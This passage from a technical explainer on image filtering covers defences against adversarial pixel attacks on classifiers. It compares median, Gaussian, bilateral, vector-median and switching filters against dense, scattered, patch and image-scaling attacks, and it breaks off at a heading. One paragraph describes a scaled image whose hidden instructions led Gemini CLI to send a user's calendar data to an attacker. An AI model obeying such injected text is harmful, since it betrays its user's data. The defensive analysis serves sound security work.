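# Image filtering as a defence against adversarial pixel injection: choosing filters and applying them to targeted regions

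## Injected pixels and the job of a filter

Image filtering is a defence against adversarial images, which are pictures altered to cause errors in a machine-learning model. A program recomputes some or all of a picture's pixels from the pixels around them before the model receives it, to try to remove the alteration and keep the content. The usual choice is a median filter, which replaces a pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, or window. Engineers have long used it against salt-and-pepper noise, the stray black and white dots left by faulty sensors and transmission errors. How well it works against a deliberate attack depends mostly on how the altered pixels are arranged.

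A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Files usually store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and research papers often rescale these values to between 0 and 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that turns this list into a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score.

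Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define an adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to a valid image x but gets a different label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies both as evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model without changing its training data. The measure used to define "close" largely determines which pixels the attacker changes.

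### Four layouts of altered pixels

In a **dense change** the attacker alters all or nearly all pixels, each by a small amount. The matching measure is the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single number in the image:

‖x − x′‖∞ = max ( |x₁ − x′₁|, …, |xₙ − x′ₙ| )

A limit ε on this distance caps the size of each change but not the number of pixels changed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the classic attack under this limit. For each number in the image, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, then moves it by ε in that direction. An ε of .007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, a classifier of that time, label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. That ε corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can hold, after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixel values to real numbers.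 A review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprints the picture.

Such small changes are enough because they add up. Suppose part of the model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who changes every input by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The limit ε stays fixed, while n is 150,528 for an ordinary input. The damage comes from the combined changes to many pixels, none of which stands out from its neighbours.

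**Scattered pixels** are the opposite bargain: a few separate pixels, often changed by a large amount. Here the measure is the L0 count,

‖x − x′‖₀ = the number of pixels i for which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

where Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs. The extreme case is a count of one. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, gather 32 studies of that case and its near relatives, going back to the first one-pixel attack in 2017. With a slightly larger budget the attack becomes close to certain. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures what is left of a model's accuracy when the attacker may set a fixed number of pixels to any value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures, ten changed pixels leave a standard model right on 0.1% of images. On ImageNet, whose pictures enter the model at 224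 by 224, fifty changed pixels leave a standard model right on about 3%. Fifty pixels are a tenth of one per cent of such a picture, so a larger image demands more altered pixels in number but far fewer as a share.

A **patch** is a connected block of altered pixels with no limit on how much each pixel changes. The standard example is a printed sticker on a road sign. A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers 2% of a 224-by-224 input. Defences built for faint, evenly spread noise tend to work poorly against patches. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a median filter that acts selectively on patches, reports that two leading earlier defences lose accuracy severely as the number of patches rises from one to four.

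The last layout exists only because of a step that most users never notice. Models usually want a fixed input size, so software shrinks each upload first, and common shrinking methods compute the small picture from a fraction of the large one's pixels. In a **scaling attack** the attacker alters just those pixels, which form a regular grid. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, made a picture of 672 by 224 pixels that looks to a person like a sheep. Resized to 224 by 224 it is a picture of a wolf, and the classifier duly labelled it "White Wolf". A similar picture, sent to the Chinese company Baidu's image service, came back as "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. In symbols, the attacker has a source picture S and a target T, and looks for the smallest change Δ that makes the resized result match:

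minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The first expression, the sum of the squared changes, keeps the large picture looking like S. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) distinguishes global modification, in which T is unrelated to S, from local modification, in which the resized picture differs from the original only in a small area, such as a black square in one corner.

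Injected pixels can now be used against AI assistants as well as classifiers. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows written instructions once a system has shrunk it. When the picture was uploaded to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, the assistant sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. A default setting let the assistant do this without asking for approval.

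### Two meanings of "spread over the whole image"

A dense change alters every pixel slightly, while scattered changes alter a few pixels that lie far apart, with untouched pixels between them. People describe both as "spread over the whole image", which hides the difference that matters most for a filter.

A three-by-three window in a patch of even grey might hold the pixel values 118, 119, 119, 120, 120, 121, 121, 122 and 122, whose median, or middle value, is 120. If an attacker changes the central pixel from 120 to white, 255, the median becomes 121. A median filter therefore replaces the white dot with 121, which is only one step from the original value. If the attacker instead raises all nine values by 2, the median also rises by 2, and the filter removes none of the change. When some values go up and others go down, the changes partly cancel, so filtering may still weaken a change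 to every pixel, but the window has no clean neighbour from which to restore the central one.

The L-infinity and L0 formulas above measure the largest change and the number of altered pixels, but they do not measure where those pixels are. Twenty altered pixels scattered across a picture have the same L0 count as twenty in a solid block, yet the median repairs the scattered pixels easily and may leave most of the block in place. A small window inside a large sticker contains only sticker pixels. The scaling attack replaces an entire picture, but the pixels it alters are scattered, which makes them easier for the median to repair. If the software shrinks an image by a factor of five in each direction and copies the nearest pixel each time, it uses one pixel in 25, so the altered pixels sit five apart with clean ones all around them.

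*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) describes the same limit geometrically. Natural-looking images form a thin region within the space of all possible grids of numbers, and an ideal filter pushes any altered image back towards that region. This works when the alteration has moved the image far from the region. If the boundary between two labels runs very close to the region, an attacker can cross it while barely leaving the region, and the filter's push is too weak to bring the image back across. Changing most pixels by one or two brightness steps is the obvious candidate for an attack that defeats the filter this way.

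Some attacks leave no outlying pixels. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) uses generated pictures in which text becomes readable only at low resolution. The attack's success rate was 67% to 69% with generic input preprocessing and 68% with no defence. The picture's broad shapes presumably form the text, and a useful filter has to preserve those shapes.

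### Where the filter sits

Software decodes an uploaded file into a grid of numbers, resizes the grid to the model's input size and passes the result to the model. Xiao and colleagues checked nine well-known models and found that each had a fixed input size, such as 224 by 224 for VGG and ResNet, 299 by 299 for Inception and 200 by 66 for a self-driving model from Nvidia. The cameras Nvidia recommended for the self-driving model produced frames from 320 by 240 to 1928 by 1208. None of these matches the model's input size, so the frames have to be resized even though the same company supplies the model and recommends the cameras.

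Against a scaling attack, a filter works only if it is applied before the image is resized. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, place their filter there, as a plug-in that leaves the rest of the chain almost unchanged. After resizing, the hidden image, such as a wolf, is a complete and ordinary picture, and a filter can only blur it slightly. If the attacker has instead set scattered pixels at the model's own input size, resizing does nothing and the order matters much less.

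The main alternative is to retrain the model on attacked images, which researchers call adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut one handwritten-digit classifier's error on dense changes from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the protection carries over poorly from one layout of changed pixels to another. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, CIFAR-10 models trained against dense changes still correctly labelled only 3% to 9% of images when the attacker could set twenty pixels. Two models trained on scattered pixels managed 35% and 58%, which is much better but still poor for a working system. Retraining doesn't help against a scaling attack, because the model already labels the picture it receives correctly.

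A filter also has practical advantages. It needs no access to the model's weights, so a company that builds on someone else's model can install one, and can switch it off if it does harm. However, filters damage clean images and are vulnerable to attackers who plan for them. A filter that repairs its input without raising an alert also leaves the operator unaware of the attack, which Quiring and colleagues gave in 2023 as a reason to develop detection alongside prevention.

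### What the attacker knows and how to score a defence

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. An adaptive attacker, who knows the filter and designs the attack to survive it, counts as white-box in this scheme.

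For filtering, it is more useful to consider separately whether an attacker knows the model, the resizing step and the filter. A scaling attack doesn't require knowing the model, only the resizing method and the output size, which are easy to find out. Xiao and colleagues inferred them by trial for cloud services from Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Trail of Bits identified them from the way each system distorted test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles. Keeping the model secret also gives little protection against scattered pixels. A random search that used only the model's outputs brought the standard CIFAR-10 model down to the same 0.1% at ten pixels, with up to 10,000 queries per image. Because the resizing step is easy to identify, Quiring and colleagues assume in their tests that every attacker knows it, and vary only whether the attacker also knows the filter.

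Several measures recur in this field. **Clean accuracy** is the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly, and the drop after filtering is the accuracy lost to the defence. **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked images that the model gives any wrong label, in an untargeted attack, or the attacker's chosen label, in a targeted one. **Recovery rate** is the share of successfully attacked images that get their original label back after filtering.

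A low attack success rate does not imply a high recovery rate. If an attack makes a network label a sheep as a wolf and filtering changes the label to fox, the targeted attack has failed but the label is still wrong. Quiring and colleagues saw this with area scaling, a resizing method that averages all the pixels. The remaining traces of the attack no longer produced the attacker's label, but the predicted label was not always right. With their median filter, 99.6% to 100% of attacked pictures recovered their original prediction, and 98.9% to 99.6% of unmodified pictures kept theirs. The second range counts all predictions that stayed the same, including those that were wrong to begin with, so it is not a measure of clean accuracy.

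The fourth measure, **PSNR** (peak signal-to-noise ratio), expresses how alike two images are, in decibels:

PSNR(A, S) = 10 · log₁₀ ( I²max / MSE(A, S) )

Imax is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255, and MSE is the mean of the squared differences between the two images. A higher PSNR means the images are more alike. Quiring and colleagues treat values above 25 dB as a strong match and call an attack a failure below 15 dB, because the tampering is then too visible. In a 224-by-224 picture, changing every value by 2 gives 42 dB. Turning fifty pixels from black to white gives 30 dB, which counts as a strong match, although anyone might notice the dots on a dark background. Doing the same to a 32-by-32 block gives 17 dB. Like the two distances, PSNR does not depend on where the changed pixels are, so it is a rough guide to what a person would notice.

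### The defender's decisions in order

The defender must first determine which pixels the attacker can change. An attacker who uploads files can set any pixel to any value, while one who uses a sticker controls a single block of pixels, and only as precisely as a camera records it. Scaling attacks work only on systems that resize their inputs. The defender then chooses a filter and window based on how many clean pixels will surround an altered one. Finally, the defender decides whether to filter before or after resizing, and whether to filter the whole image or only the suspect pixels.

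The filter acts on every picture, but attacks are usually rare. If one upload in a thousand is hostile, a filter that lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point causes about ten honest pictures to be misclassified for each attack it could stop. A selective filter, which leaves most pixels alone, can reduce these errors. Testing comes last and has to include an attacker who knows every choice made so far, because a good recovery rate against old attack images is no evidence about new ones made with the filter in mind.

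## Choosing a filter and its window

Most general-purpose filters follow the same procedure. A program centres a small square window on a pixel, computes one number from the values inside it, writes that number at the same position in a new picture, and then moves the window by one pixel. It always reads from the old picture, so earlier results do not affect later ones. A 3×3 window holds nine values and a 5×5 window holds 25. The computation applied to those values determines which altered pixels disappear and which only fade.

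### Filters that average

The mean filter adds up the values in the window and divides by their number. If I(q) is the value of pixel q, and Ω is the window of n pixels around pixel p, the new value is

mean(p) = (1/n) · Σ I(q), summed over every q in Ω

In this example, an attacker has changed one pixel in a dark part of a grey picture from 22 to white, 255. The 3×3 window centred on that pixel now has 20, 21, 22 in its top row, 23, 255, 22 in the middle row and 21, 24, 22 in the bottom row. The nine values add up to 430, so their mean is 47.8. Without the attack it would have been 21.9. A mean filter removes the white dot but leaves a smudge, because the altered pixel also lies in the windows of its eight neighbours and raises the mean by about 26 in all nine. Those increases add up to 233, the brightness the attacker added.

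A Gaussian filter, or Gaussian blur, is a mean that gives more weight to pixels nearer the centre. The weight of a pixel at distance d from the centre is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), and a larger σ gives a stronger blur. A common 3×3 version gives the centre a weight of 4/16, the four pixels beside it 2/16 each and the corners 1/16 each. In the example, it changes the white pixel's value to 80. This is worse than the plain mean because the altered pixel has a quarter of the weight.

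Both filters are linear, which means that for a clean picture x and an attacker's change δ,

F(x + δ) = F(x) + F(δ)

A linear filter acts on the attacker's change independently of the picture, so doubling the change doubles what remains after filtering. The filter can only cancel changes of opposite sign within the same window, and how well that works depends on how finely they alternate. *Checkerboard* (2026) measured this for backdoor attacks, a different threat in which an attacker alters training images so that the model later responds to a hidden pattern. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, the finest pattern still worked 96% of the time after a blur with σ = 0.5, but less than 1% of the time with σ = 1. A coarser pattern worked 71% of the time with σ = 1 and 51% with σ = 2. When the attacker doubled the strength of the coarse pattern, it worked 98% of the time even under the strongest blur.

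### Filters that sort

The median filter sorts the values and takes the middle one:

median(p) = the middle value of { I(q) : q in Ω }

The sorted values in the window above are 20, 21, 21, 22, 22, 22, 23, 24, 255. The median is the fifth value, 22, which was the pixel's value before the attack. Any centre value above 22 would have given the same result. The attack also barely changes the medians of the eight neighbouring windows.

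An attacker has to control five of nine values to push their median outside the range of the clean ones. For a window of n values, the attacker needs (n + 1)/2, which is 13 in a 5×5 window and 25 in a 7×7 window. If only four of the nine values are altered, the median must still lie between the lowest and highest of the five clean ones. In the dark window above, four white pixels could not raise the output past 24. The mean has no such protection, because even one altered value shifts it in proportion to that value's weight.

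This guarantee is weaker at an edge, where the clean values cover a wide range. Suppose a window straddles the outline of an object and holds five pixels of value 20 and four of value 200. The median is 20. If the attacker turns one of the dark pixels white, the sorted list has four values of 20 followed by four of 200, so the median jumps to 200 and the outline moves by one pixel. The damage is usually slight because the new value still belongs in the neighbourhood, but "half the window" is a safe rule only where the picture is fairly flat.

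The minimum and maximum filters also sort the values, and take the first or the last, which in the example are 20 and 255. A minimum filter removes white dots, but it also trims one pixel from every side of a bright object and turns a single black dot into a black 3×3 square. The maximum filter does the reverse. Some programs run a minimum filter and then a maximum filter, which restores large bright objects to their original size but also restores the black dot. An attacker who can choose the colour can therefore get past either filter with one pixel, so neither is a sensible general defence. They make more sense when the defender knows that the alteration can only brighten or only darken pixels.

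### Filters that compare before they average

A bilateral filter is a Gaussian blur with a second weight, which depends on how similar two pixels are in value:

bilateral(p) = (1/W) · Σ I(q) · Gₛ(‖p − q‖) · Gᵣ(|I(p) − I(q)|)

Gₛ weights pixels by distance and Gᵣ by similarity. Both have the Gaussian form above, with widths σₛ and σᵣ. W is the sum of all the weights and keeps the result on the usual scale. Pixels across an edge differ strongly from the centre pixel and contribute almost nothing, so edges stay sharp while the areas between them become smooth. As σᵣ grows, Gᵣ becomes nearly constant and the filter approaches an ordinary Gaussian blur.

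The same property makes the bilateral filter a poor choice against scattered pixels with large changes. With σᵣ at about 25 brightness steps, a neighbour that differs by 8 steps keeps 95% of its weight. The neighbours of the white dot differ from it by about 233 steps, so their weights fall below 10⁻¹⁷. The weighted average then consists almost entirely of the dot's own value, so the filter preserves the dot at 255, as it would an edge.

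The bilateral filter suits attacks that make small changes to every pixel, though the measured gains are modest. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on filtered pictures and then attacked them with changes of this kind. On CIFAR-10, ten passes of the filter raised accuracy from 3.5% to 10% under a simple one-step attack, but only from 0.2% to 1% under a stronger attack that takes many small steps. On Imagenet10, a set of larger pictures where the attack could change each pixel by only half as much, the filter raised accuracy under the stronger attack from 11% to 27%. When they compared filters under the one-step attack, adding random noise to the picture worked best. Twenty bilateral passes came second when the attack was weak, but the median filter lost accuracy more gradually than the bilateral filter as the attack grew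 stronger.

*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021), an older comparison with similar results, tested Gaussian, bilateral and median filters against patterns that a formula generates without any access to the model. On CIFAR-10, the two best defences were the bilateral filter and a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to remove noise. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a filter modelled on the electrical links between cells in the retina, and reports that it beats other filters and simple transformations against strong attacks. The filter is easy to tune because its only setting is the conductance of the links. Networks that redraw the whole image can do better still, but they need far more computation.

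Non-local means compares small patches, whereas the bilateral filter compares single pixels. Wan and Lee designed circuits for it in *Image Pre-processor for Robust Deep Neural Network Inference Hardware*. For each pixel, the circuit compares the 3×3 patch around it, value by value, with the 3×3 patch around each of the 49 positions in the surrounding 7×7 area, and gives similar patches a high weight. The new value is the weighted average of the 49 pixels. The filter preserves repeated texture, such as brickwork, well because it averages one brick with another. The patch around an isolated white dot is unlike every other patch nearby, so the other positions get small weights and much of the dot tends to remain.

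Each new pixel takes 3 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 441 pixel comparisons, or about 22 million for a 224-by-224 picture. Wan and Lee found that they could skip two thirds of the comparisons by storing and reusing earlier results, but the extra memory traffic raised energy use to about 1.8 times that of the simpler design.

Their 3×3 median circuit needs much less computation. When the window slides along by one pixel, six of the nine values stay in it, so the circuit keeps them partly sorted and only has to fit in three new ones. At a clock rate of 10 MHz, very slow for a modern chip, it filtered 67 pictures of the usual ImageNet size per second. On an ordinary computer, the time a small median filter takes rarely matters compared with the time the model takes. Even the bilateral filter needs little computation by comparison. Stalder and colleagues put ten passes over a CIFAR-10 picture at 3.6 million operations,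 against 1.7 billion for the smallest of the large networks they tested.

### How large a window

A larger window removes larger clusters of altered pixels. In a flat area, the median erases a solid block in one pass if the block fills less than half of the window. So a 3×3 window clears a 2×2 block (4 of 9 pixels), a 5×5 window clears a 3×3 block (9 of 25) and a 7×7 window clears a 4×4 block (16 of 49). A 32×32 sticker has 1,024 pixels and would need a 47×47 window, which would erase most of what makes a 224×224 picture recognisable.

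Running a small filter several times partly substitutes for using a larger one. Under a 3×3 median, a 3×3 block loses its corners in the first pass, shrinks to a single pixel in the second, and disappears in the third. A 4×4 block also loses its corners in the first pass, but each of the twelve remaining pixels then has at least five altered pixels in its window, counting itself, so further passes leave them unchanged.

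The same arithmetic applies to the picture's own details, because the median cannot distinguish a 3×3 block that an attacker added from a 3×3 detail in the original. A line one pixel wide fills three of the nine places in a 3×3 window, so the median deletes it. A 5×5 window deletes lines two pixels wide, and a 7×7 window deletes lines three pixels wide. The median preserves the straight edges of large objects, but sharp corners lose a pixel or more. *A Fast Switching Filter for Impulsive Noise Removal from Color Images* (Celebi, Kingravi and colleagues, 2010) shows the effect on a photograph of a cat, where filters that process every pixel remove the noise very well but also blur the whiskers.

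A 3×3 window is nearly always enough for separate pixels. If an attacker alters one pixel in ten at random, a 3×3 window contains a majority of altered pixels (five or more) about 0.1% of the time. At three in ten, this rises to about 10%, but a 5×5 window contains a majority (thirteen or more) less than 2% of the time. Known attacks with scattered pixels alter far fewer than this, and the greater risk is that the attacker deliberately places altered pixels together, not that they fall together by chance.

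The size of the image matters as much as the size of the window. A five-pixel window spans nearly a sixth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, but about a 45th of the width of a 224-pixel image. A defender who copies a window size from a paper should check the size of the images used in that paper.

Even-sized windows and image borders can both cause problems for a median filter. Some defences use a 2×2 window because it preserves more detail, but its four values have no single middle one. The software has to pick one of the two central values or average them, so different libraries may produce different images. At the border, the window extends past the edge of the image, and the software has to fill in the missing values. If it uses zeros, five of the nine values in a 3×3 corner window are zero, and the median turns the corner pixel black. If it repeats the border pixels, the corner pixel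 counts four times and the two beside it count twice each. Two altered pixels are then enough to control the median in a corner, compared with five in the middle of the image.

### Colour

A program can apply a median filter to the red, green and blue channels separately, but the three median values may then come from different pixels. If a window held equal numbers of pure red, pure green and pure blue pixels, more than half of the values in each channel would be zero, so the result would be black, a colour that none of the pixels had. Combining values from different pixels produces false colours along the edges between coloured areas.

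The vector median filter avoids the problem by treating each colour as a point in three-dimensional space. For each pixel in the window, it adds up the distances to all the others and picks the pixel with the smallest total:

VM = the xᵢ in Ω that minimises Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The vector median filter always outputs a pixel that was already in the window. It resists outliers for much the same reason as the ordinary median. Suppose a window holds four identical white pixels and five nearly identical dark ones, with a distance D between white and dark. Each white pixel's distances to the others total 5D, while each dark pixel's total little more than 4D. The filter picks the pixel with the smallest total, so it outputs a dark one. With five white pixels and four dark ones, it would output a white one. The filter computes 36 distances for a 3×3 window and 300 for a 5×5 one, so the computation grows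 quickly with window size. *Filtered-ViT* builds a vector median into a vision transformer, a type of model that processes an image as a set of tiles.

If an attacker or a noisy sensor has shifted every pixel a little, a filter that chooses an existing pixel cannot average the shift away, because every candidate carries some of it. *On the reduction of mixed Gaussian and impulsive noise in heavily corrupted color images* identifies this as a weakness of the vector median in pictures that have both stray dots and faint overall noise.

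Channel-by-channel median filtering can create false colours, but in one test it removed heavy noise better than the vector median. Morillas, Gregori and Sapena (2011), in *Adaptive Marginal Median Filter for Colour Images*, added random values independently to the three channels of four test pictures and filtered them with 3×3 windows. With noise in 10% of the values, which affects 27% of the pixels, 0.9% of the pixels in a picture of boats still stood out from their neighbours after channel-by-channel filtering, and 0.7% after the vector median. With noise in 40% of the values, the figures were 6.5% for channel-by-channel filtering and 10.2% for the vector median. At that level most pixels had at least one bad channel, so the vector median often had no clean pixel to choose.

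The channel-by-channel filter had the highest PSNR, the measure of similarity to the original, at every noise level on all four pictures. Morillas and colleagues nevertheless advise against it because of the false colours. They propose a compromise that takes the three pixels closest to the vector median, including the vector median itself, and filters only those channel by channel. They are concerned with how a picture looks to people. A defender can test whether a fringe of odd colour along an edge also affects the classifier by running both versions through it.

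### Filters that test a pixel first

All the filters so far recompute every pixel, including the great majority that nobody has altered. A switching filter first tests whether a pixel is an outlier and replaces it only if it fails the test. (The selective median filter against scaling attacks works differently: it recomputes the pixels that the resizing step reads, whether or not they look suspicious.) A fast and simple test counts the neighbours that resemble the pixel. The program keeps the centre pixel x if

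the number of neighbours xⱼ with ‖x − xⱼ‖ ≤ T is at least m

and otherwise replaces it with the vector median. Common settings for a 3×3 window are m = 3 and T = 45, on a scale where the distance from black to white is about 442. The white dot in the earlier example lies about 400 from each of its neighbours and fails at once. A clean pixel often passes after three comparisons, which is why such filters are fast.

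If the threshold T is too low, the filter flags fine texture as noise and blurs it, and if it is too high, the filter lets moderate alterations through. To choose theirs, Celebi and colleagues added noise to 100 varied pictures and ran their filter on them with many combinations of settings. For each picture they listed the best 5% of combinations by a measure of visible colour error, then looked for ranges that the lists had in common. This gave separate thresholds for hue (10 degrees out of 360), saturation (10 out of 100) and lightness (48 out of 255). Other filters adjust the threshold to the window and allow larger differences where the picture is busy.

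In their measurements, the test reduced both error and running time. On a photograph of a baboon with finely detailed fur, noise in 5% of the pixels gave an average error of 3.0 brightness steps per value. The plain vector median raised this to 10.6, so by that measure the filter did more harm than the noise. The switching filter lowered it to 2.4 in about a seventh of the time the plain filter took. The mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, fell from 445 to 317 with the plain vector median and to 102 with the switching filter. On a smoother picture of parrots, the plain vector median cut the average error from 3.1 to 0.5, and the switching filter cut it to under 0.1.

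Celebi, Kingravi and Aslandogan (2010), in *Nonlinear Vector Filtering for Impulsive Noise Removal from Color Images*, compared 48 filters on 100 pictures. The four that did well at every noise level and on every measure all check whether a pixel is noisy before replacing it, as do nine of the ten fastest. Only the peer group filter ranked very high on both quality and speed. It sorts the neighbours by their colour distance from the centre pixel and looks for a sudden jump in distance among the closest ones.

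These results are for random noise, and an attacker can study the test. With T = 45, a pixel may differ from its neighbours by up to 25 steps in each channel and still count as clean. With m = 3, the counting test also misses a 2×2 block of identical altered pixels, which an ordinary 3×3 median would erase. Each pixel in the block has exactly three matching neighbours, so all four count as clean. Raising m to 4 catches the block, but more genuine detail then fails the test.

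Malinski, Radlak and Smolka (2021), in *Is large improvement in efficiency of impulsive noise removal in color images still possible?*, measured the two stages separately on 100 pictures of 640 by 480 pixels, with random colours in 10% to 50% of the pixels. At 10% noise, a neighbour-counting test classified 99.2% of pixels correctly and a neural network 99.96%. On a picture of that size, 99.2% accuracy leaves about 2,400 misjudged pixels, many times the number that a typical scattered-pixel attack changes. If false alarms are similarly common on clean pictures, most of the pixels the filter replaces will be ones that the attack did not change. This does little harm in smooth areas, where the replacement is close to the original.

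The quality of the restored picture also depends on how the filter fills the gaps. With the neighbour-counting test and a simple fill from the surrounding pixels, the restored pictures reached a PSNR of 36.8 dB. Using the network for detection instead raised this to 40.1 dB, and filling the gaps with a second network added another 4.2 dB. In a defence, these networks add a risk that a median filter does not, because an attacker can target them as well as the classifier.

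Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and Smolka (2021), in *Defending against sparse adversarial attacks using impulsive noise reduction filters*, tested a set of leading impulse-noise filters against attacks that change scattered pixels. They filtered images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark before passing them to a classifier. The filters made the classifier highly robust against these attacks without significantly lowering its accuracy on unaltered signs.

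The experiments by Radlak and colleagues do not support their claim that the filters can be used against any type of attack. An impulse-noise filter relies on clean pixels around each altered one. The attacks they tested leave plenty of these, but a dense change or a sticker does not. Road signs are also easy for this kind of filter because they have bold shapes and flat colours. The experiments are good evidence that noise filters can remove scattered pixels from simple pictures. The 2026 tests by Stalder and colleagues use dense changes, so they neither confirm nor weaken that finding.

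The costs below are per pixel for a 3×3 window, except for non-local means, which uses the 7×7 search area described above.

| Filter | What it removes | What it damages | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Fine changes that alternate in sign; only spreads a single outlier | Edges and all fine detail | Very low: nine additions, or fewer with running totals |
| Gaussian | Much the same as the mean | Edges and texture, more as σ grows | Very low: nine multiplications |
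| Median | Scattered pixels and clusters that fill less than half the window | Thin lines, sharp corners, small objects; false colours if run on each channel | Low: a partial sort of nine values per channel |
| Minimum or maximum | Only bright dots (minimum) or only dark dots (maximum) | Size of objects; enlarges dots of the opposite kind | Very low: eight comparisons per channel |
| Bilateral | Slight changes in smooth areas; leaves strong outliers in place | Faint texture | Moderate: about 290 operations |
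| Non-local means | Slight changes, especially in repeated texture; tends to leave isolated outliers | Faint detail that occurs only once | High: 441 pixel comparisons |
| Vector median | Scattered pixels and small clusters, without false colours | Thin lines and fine texture | Moderate: 36 colour distances |
| Switching filter | Strong outliers that fail the test; misses matching clusters and moderate changes | Little, apart from fine detail that fails the test | Low: three to eight colour distances, plus a replacement for each pixel that fails |

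## Filtering the whole image

The simplest defence applies one filter to every pixel of every incoming image. The defender doesn't need to know where the altered pixels are, or whether there are any. Even with only nine altered pixels, the result depends heavily on their layout.

### Nine white pixels

Suppose an attacker turns nine pixels white (255) on a plain grey background of value 120. If the pixels are far enough apart that no 3×3 window holds more than one, the median is 120 everywhere and a median filter removes them all. The filter also removes them if they form a square grid with one clean pixel between neighbours, because no window holds more than four white values and five are needed for a majority. A straight line of nine touching pixels is removed too.

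If the nine pixels form a solid 3×3 block instead, the window around each corner pixel holds four white values and five grey ones, so the corners turn grey. The window around the middle pixel of each side holds six white values, and the window around the centre holds nine, so those five pixels stay white in the shape of a plus sign. The attacker changes nine pixels by 135 steps in every case, but the filter removes either all of them or only four, depending on how they are arranged.

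*MOAT* (2026), a defence against attacks that make vision transformers do needless work, uses a median filter as one of its steps. The paper says the filter suppresses noise concentrated in a region smaller than the window. This overstates the filter's effect, because the two middle pixels of a two-by-three block survive a 3×3 median filter.

A median filter removes only the four corner pixels of a plain 32-by-32-pixel sticker and leaves the other 1,020. It also smooths any fine pattern printed on the sticker, which may weaken the sticker's effect a little, but *Filtered-ViT* points out that a fixed median cannot adapt to a patch. By contrast, the filter removes nearly all the widely spaced pixels of a scaling attack if it runs before resizing.

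### When altered pixels meet by chance

Suppose an attacker picks a share p of the pixels at random and sets them all to the same extreme value. On a plain background, the 3×3 median fails wherever at least five of the nine values in the window are altered. The chance of that is

P(p) = Σ C(9, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of nine. For small p the sum is close to 126·p⁵, so halving the number of altered pixels makes failure about 32 times rarer. The last two columns give the average number of wrong pixels in a 224-by-224 picture, leaving aside its border.

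| Share altered | Chance that the median fails | Wrong pixels before | Wrong pixels after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003% | 2,509 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.09% | 5,018 | 45 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 10,035 | 980 |
| 30% | 9.9% | 15,053 | 4,960 |
| 50% | 50% | 25,088 | 25,088 |

The median filter fails most often when all the altered pixels have the same extreme value. If half are black and half are white, they sort to opposite ends of the list and offset each other, so the median fails only when one colour fills at least five of the nine places in the window. At p = 30%, this lowers the failure rate from 9.9% to about 1.1%.

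The table describes random noise. An attacker instead chooses the pixels that change the model's scores most, and these may well lie close together on the object, so a real attack can be more effective with fewer pixels.

### Why a dense change survives

When the change is dense, the filter window contains no clean values for the median to restore. If an attacker moves every pixel in a flat area of value 120 to either 118 or 122, the median of any nine pixels is also 118 or 122. Filtering may change which pixels are too high and which are too low, but every pixel is still off by 2.

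The rearrangement weakens the attack somewhat, because the attacker chose each pixel's direction to fit the model's weights. If the directions vary at random from pixel to pixel, a filtered pixel keeps its original direction whenever at least four of its eight neighbours share it, which happens 64% of the time. The other 36% of pixels now work against the attack, so for a model that simply adds up weighted inputs, a net 27% of the original effect remains. A 3×3 mean would leave 11%, so on flat areas the median is a weaker defence than the mean against a dense change.

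Even 27% of the attack may be enough when it alters 150,528 values at once. In detailed areas, the median filter gives a different result but not a better one. The image's own values vary there by more than the attack changes them, so the filter mostly selects the same pixel it would have selected without the attack, and that pixel still carries its alteration.

*Improving Robustness with Image Filtering* (Terzi, Carletti and Susto, 2021) describes the patterns of dense attacks as both local and non-local. Each change acts on its immediate neighbours, but the attacker also coordinates pixels far apart, and their effects accumulate as the network combines increasingly large areas. A 3×3 window can disturb only the local part of the pattern. The paper's own filter goes further than smoothing by repeatedly merging neighbouring areas of similar colour and giving each merged area its average colour,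 which leaves far fewer independent values for an attacker to exploit.

### What feature squeezing repaired

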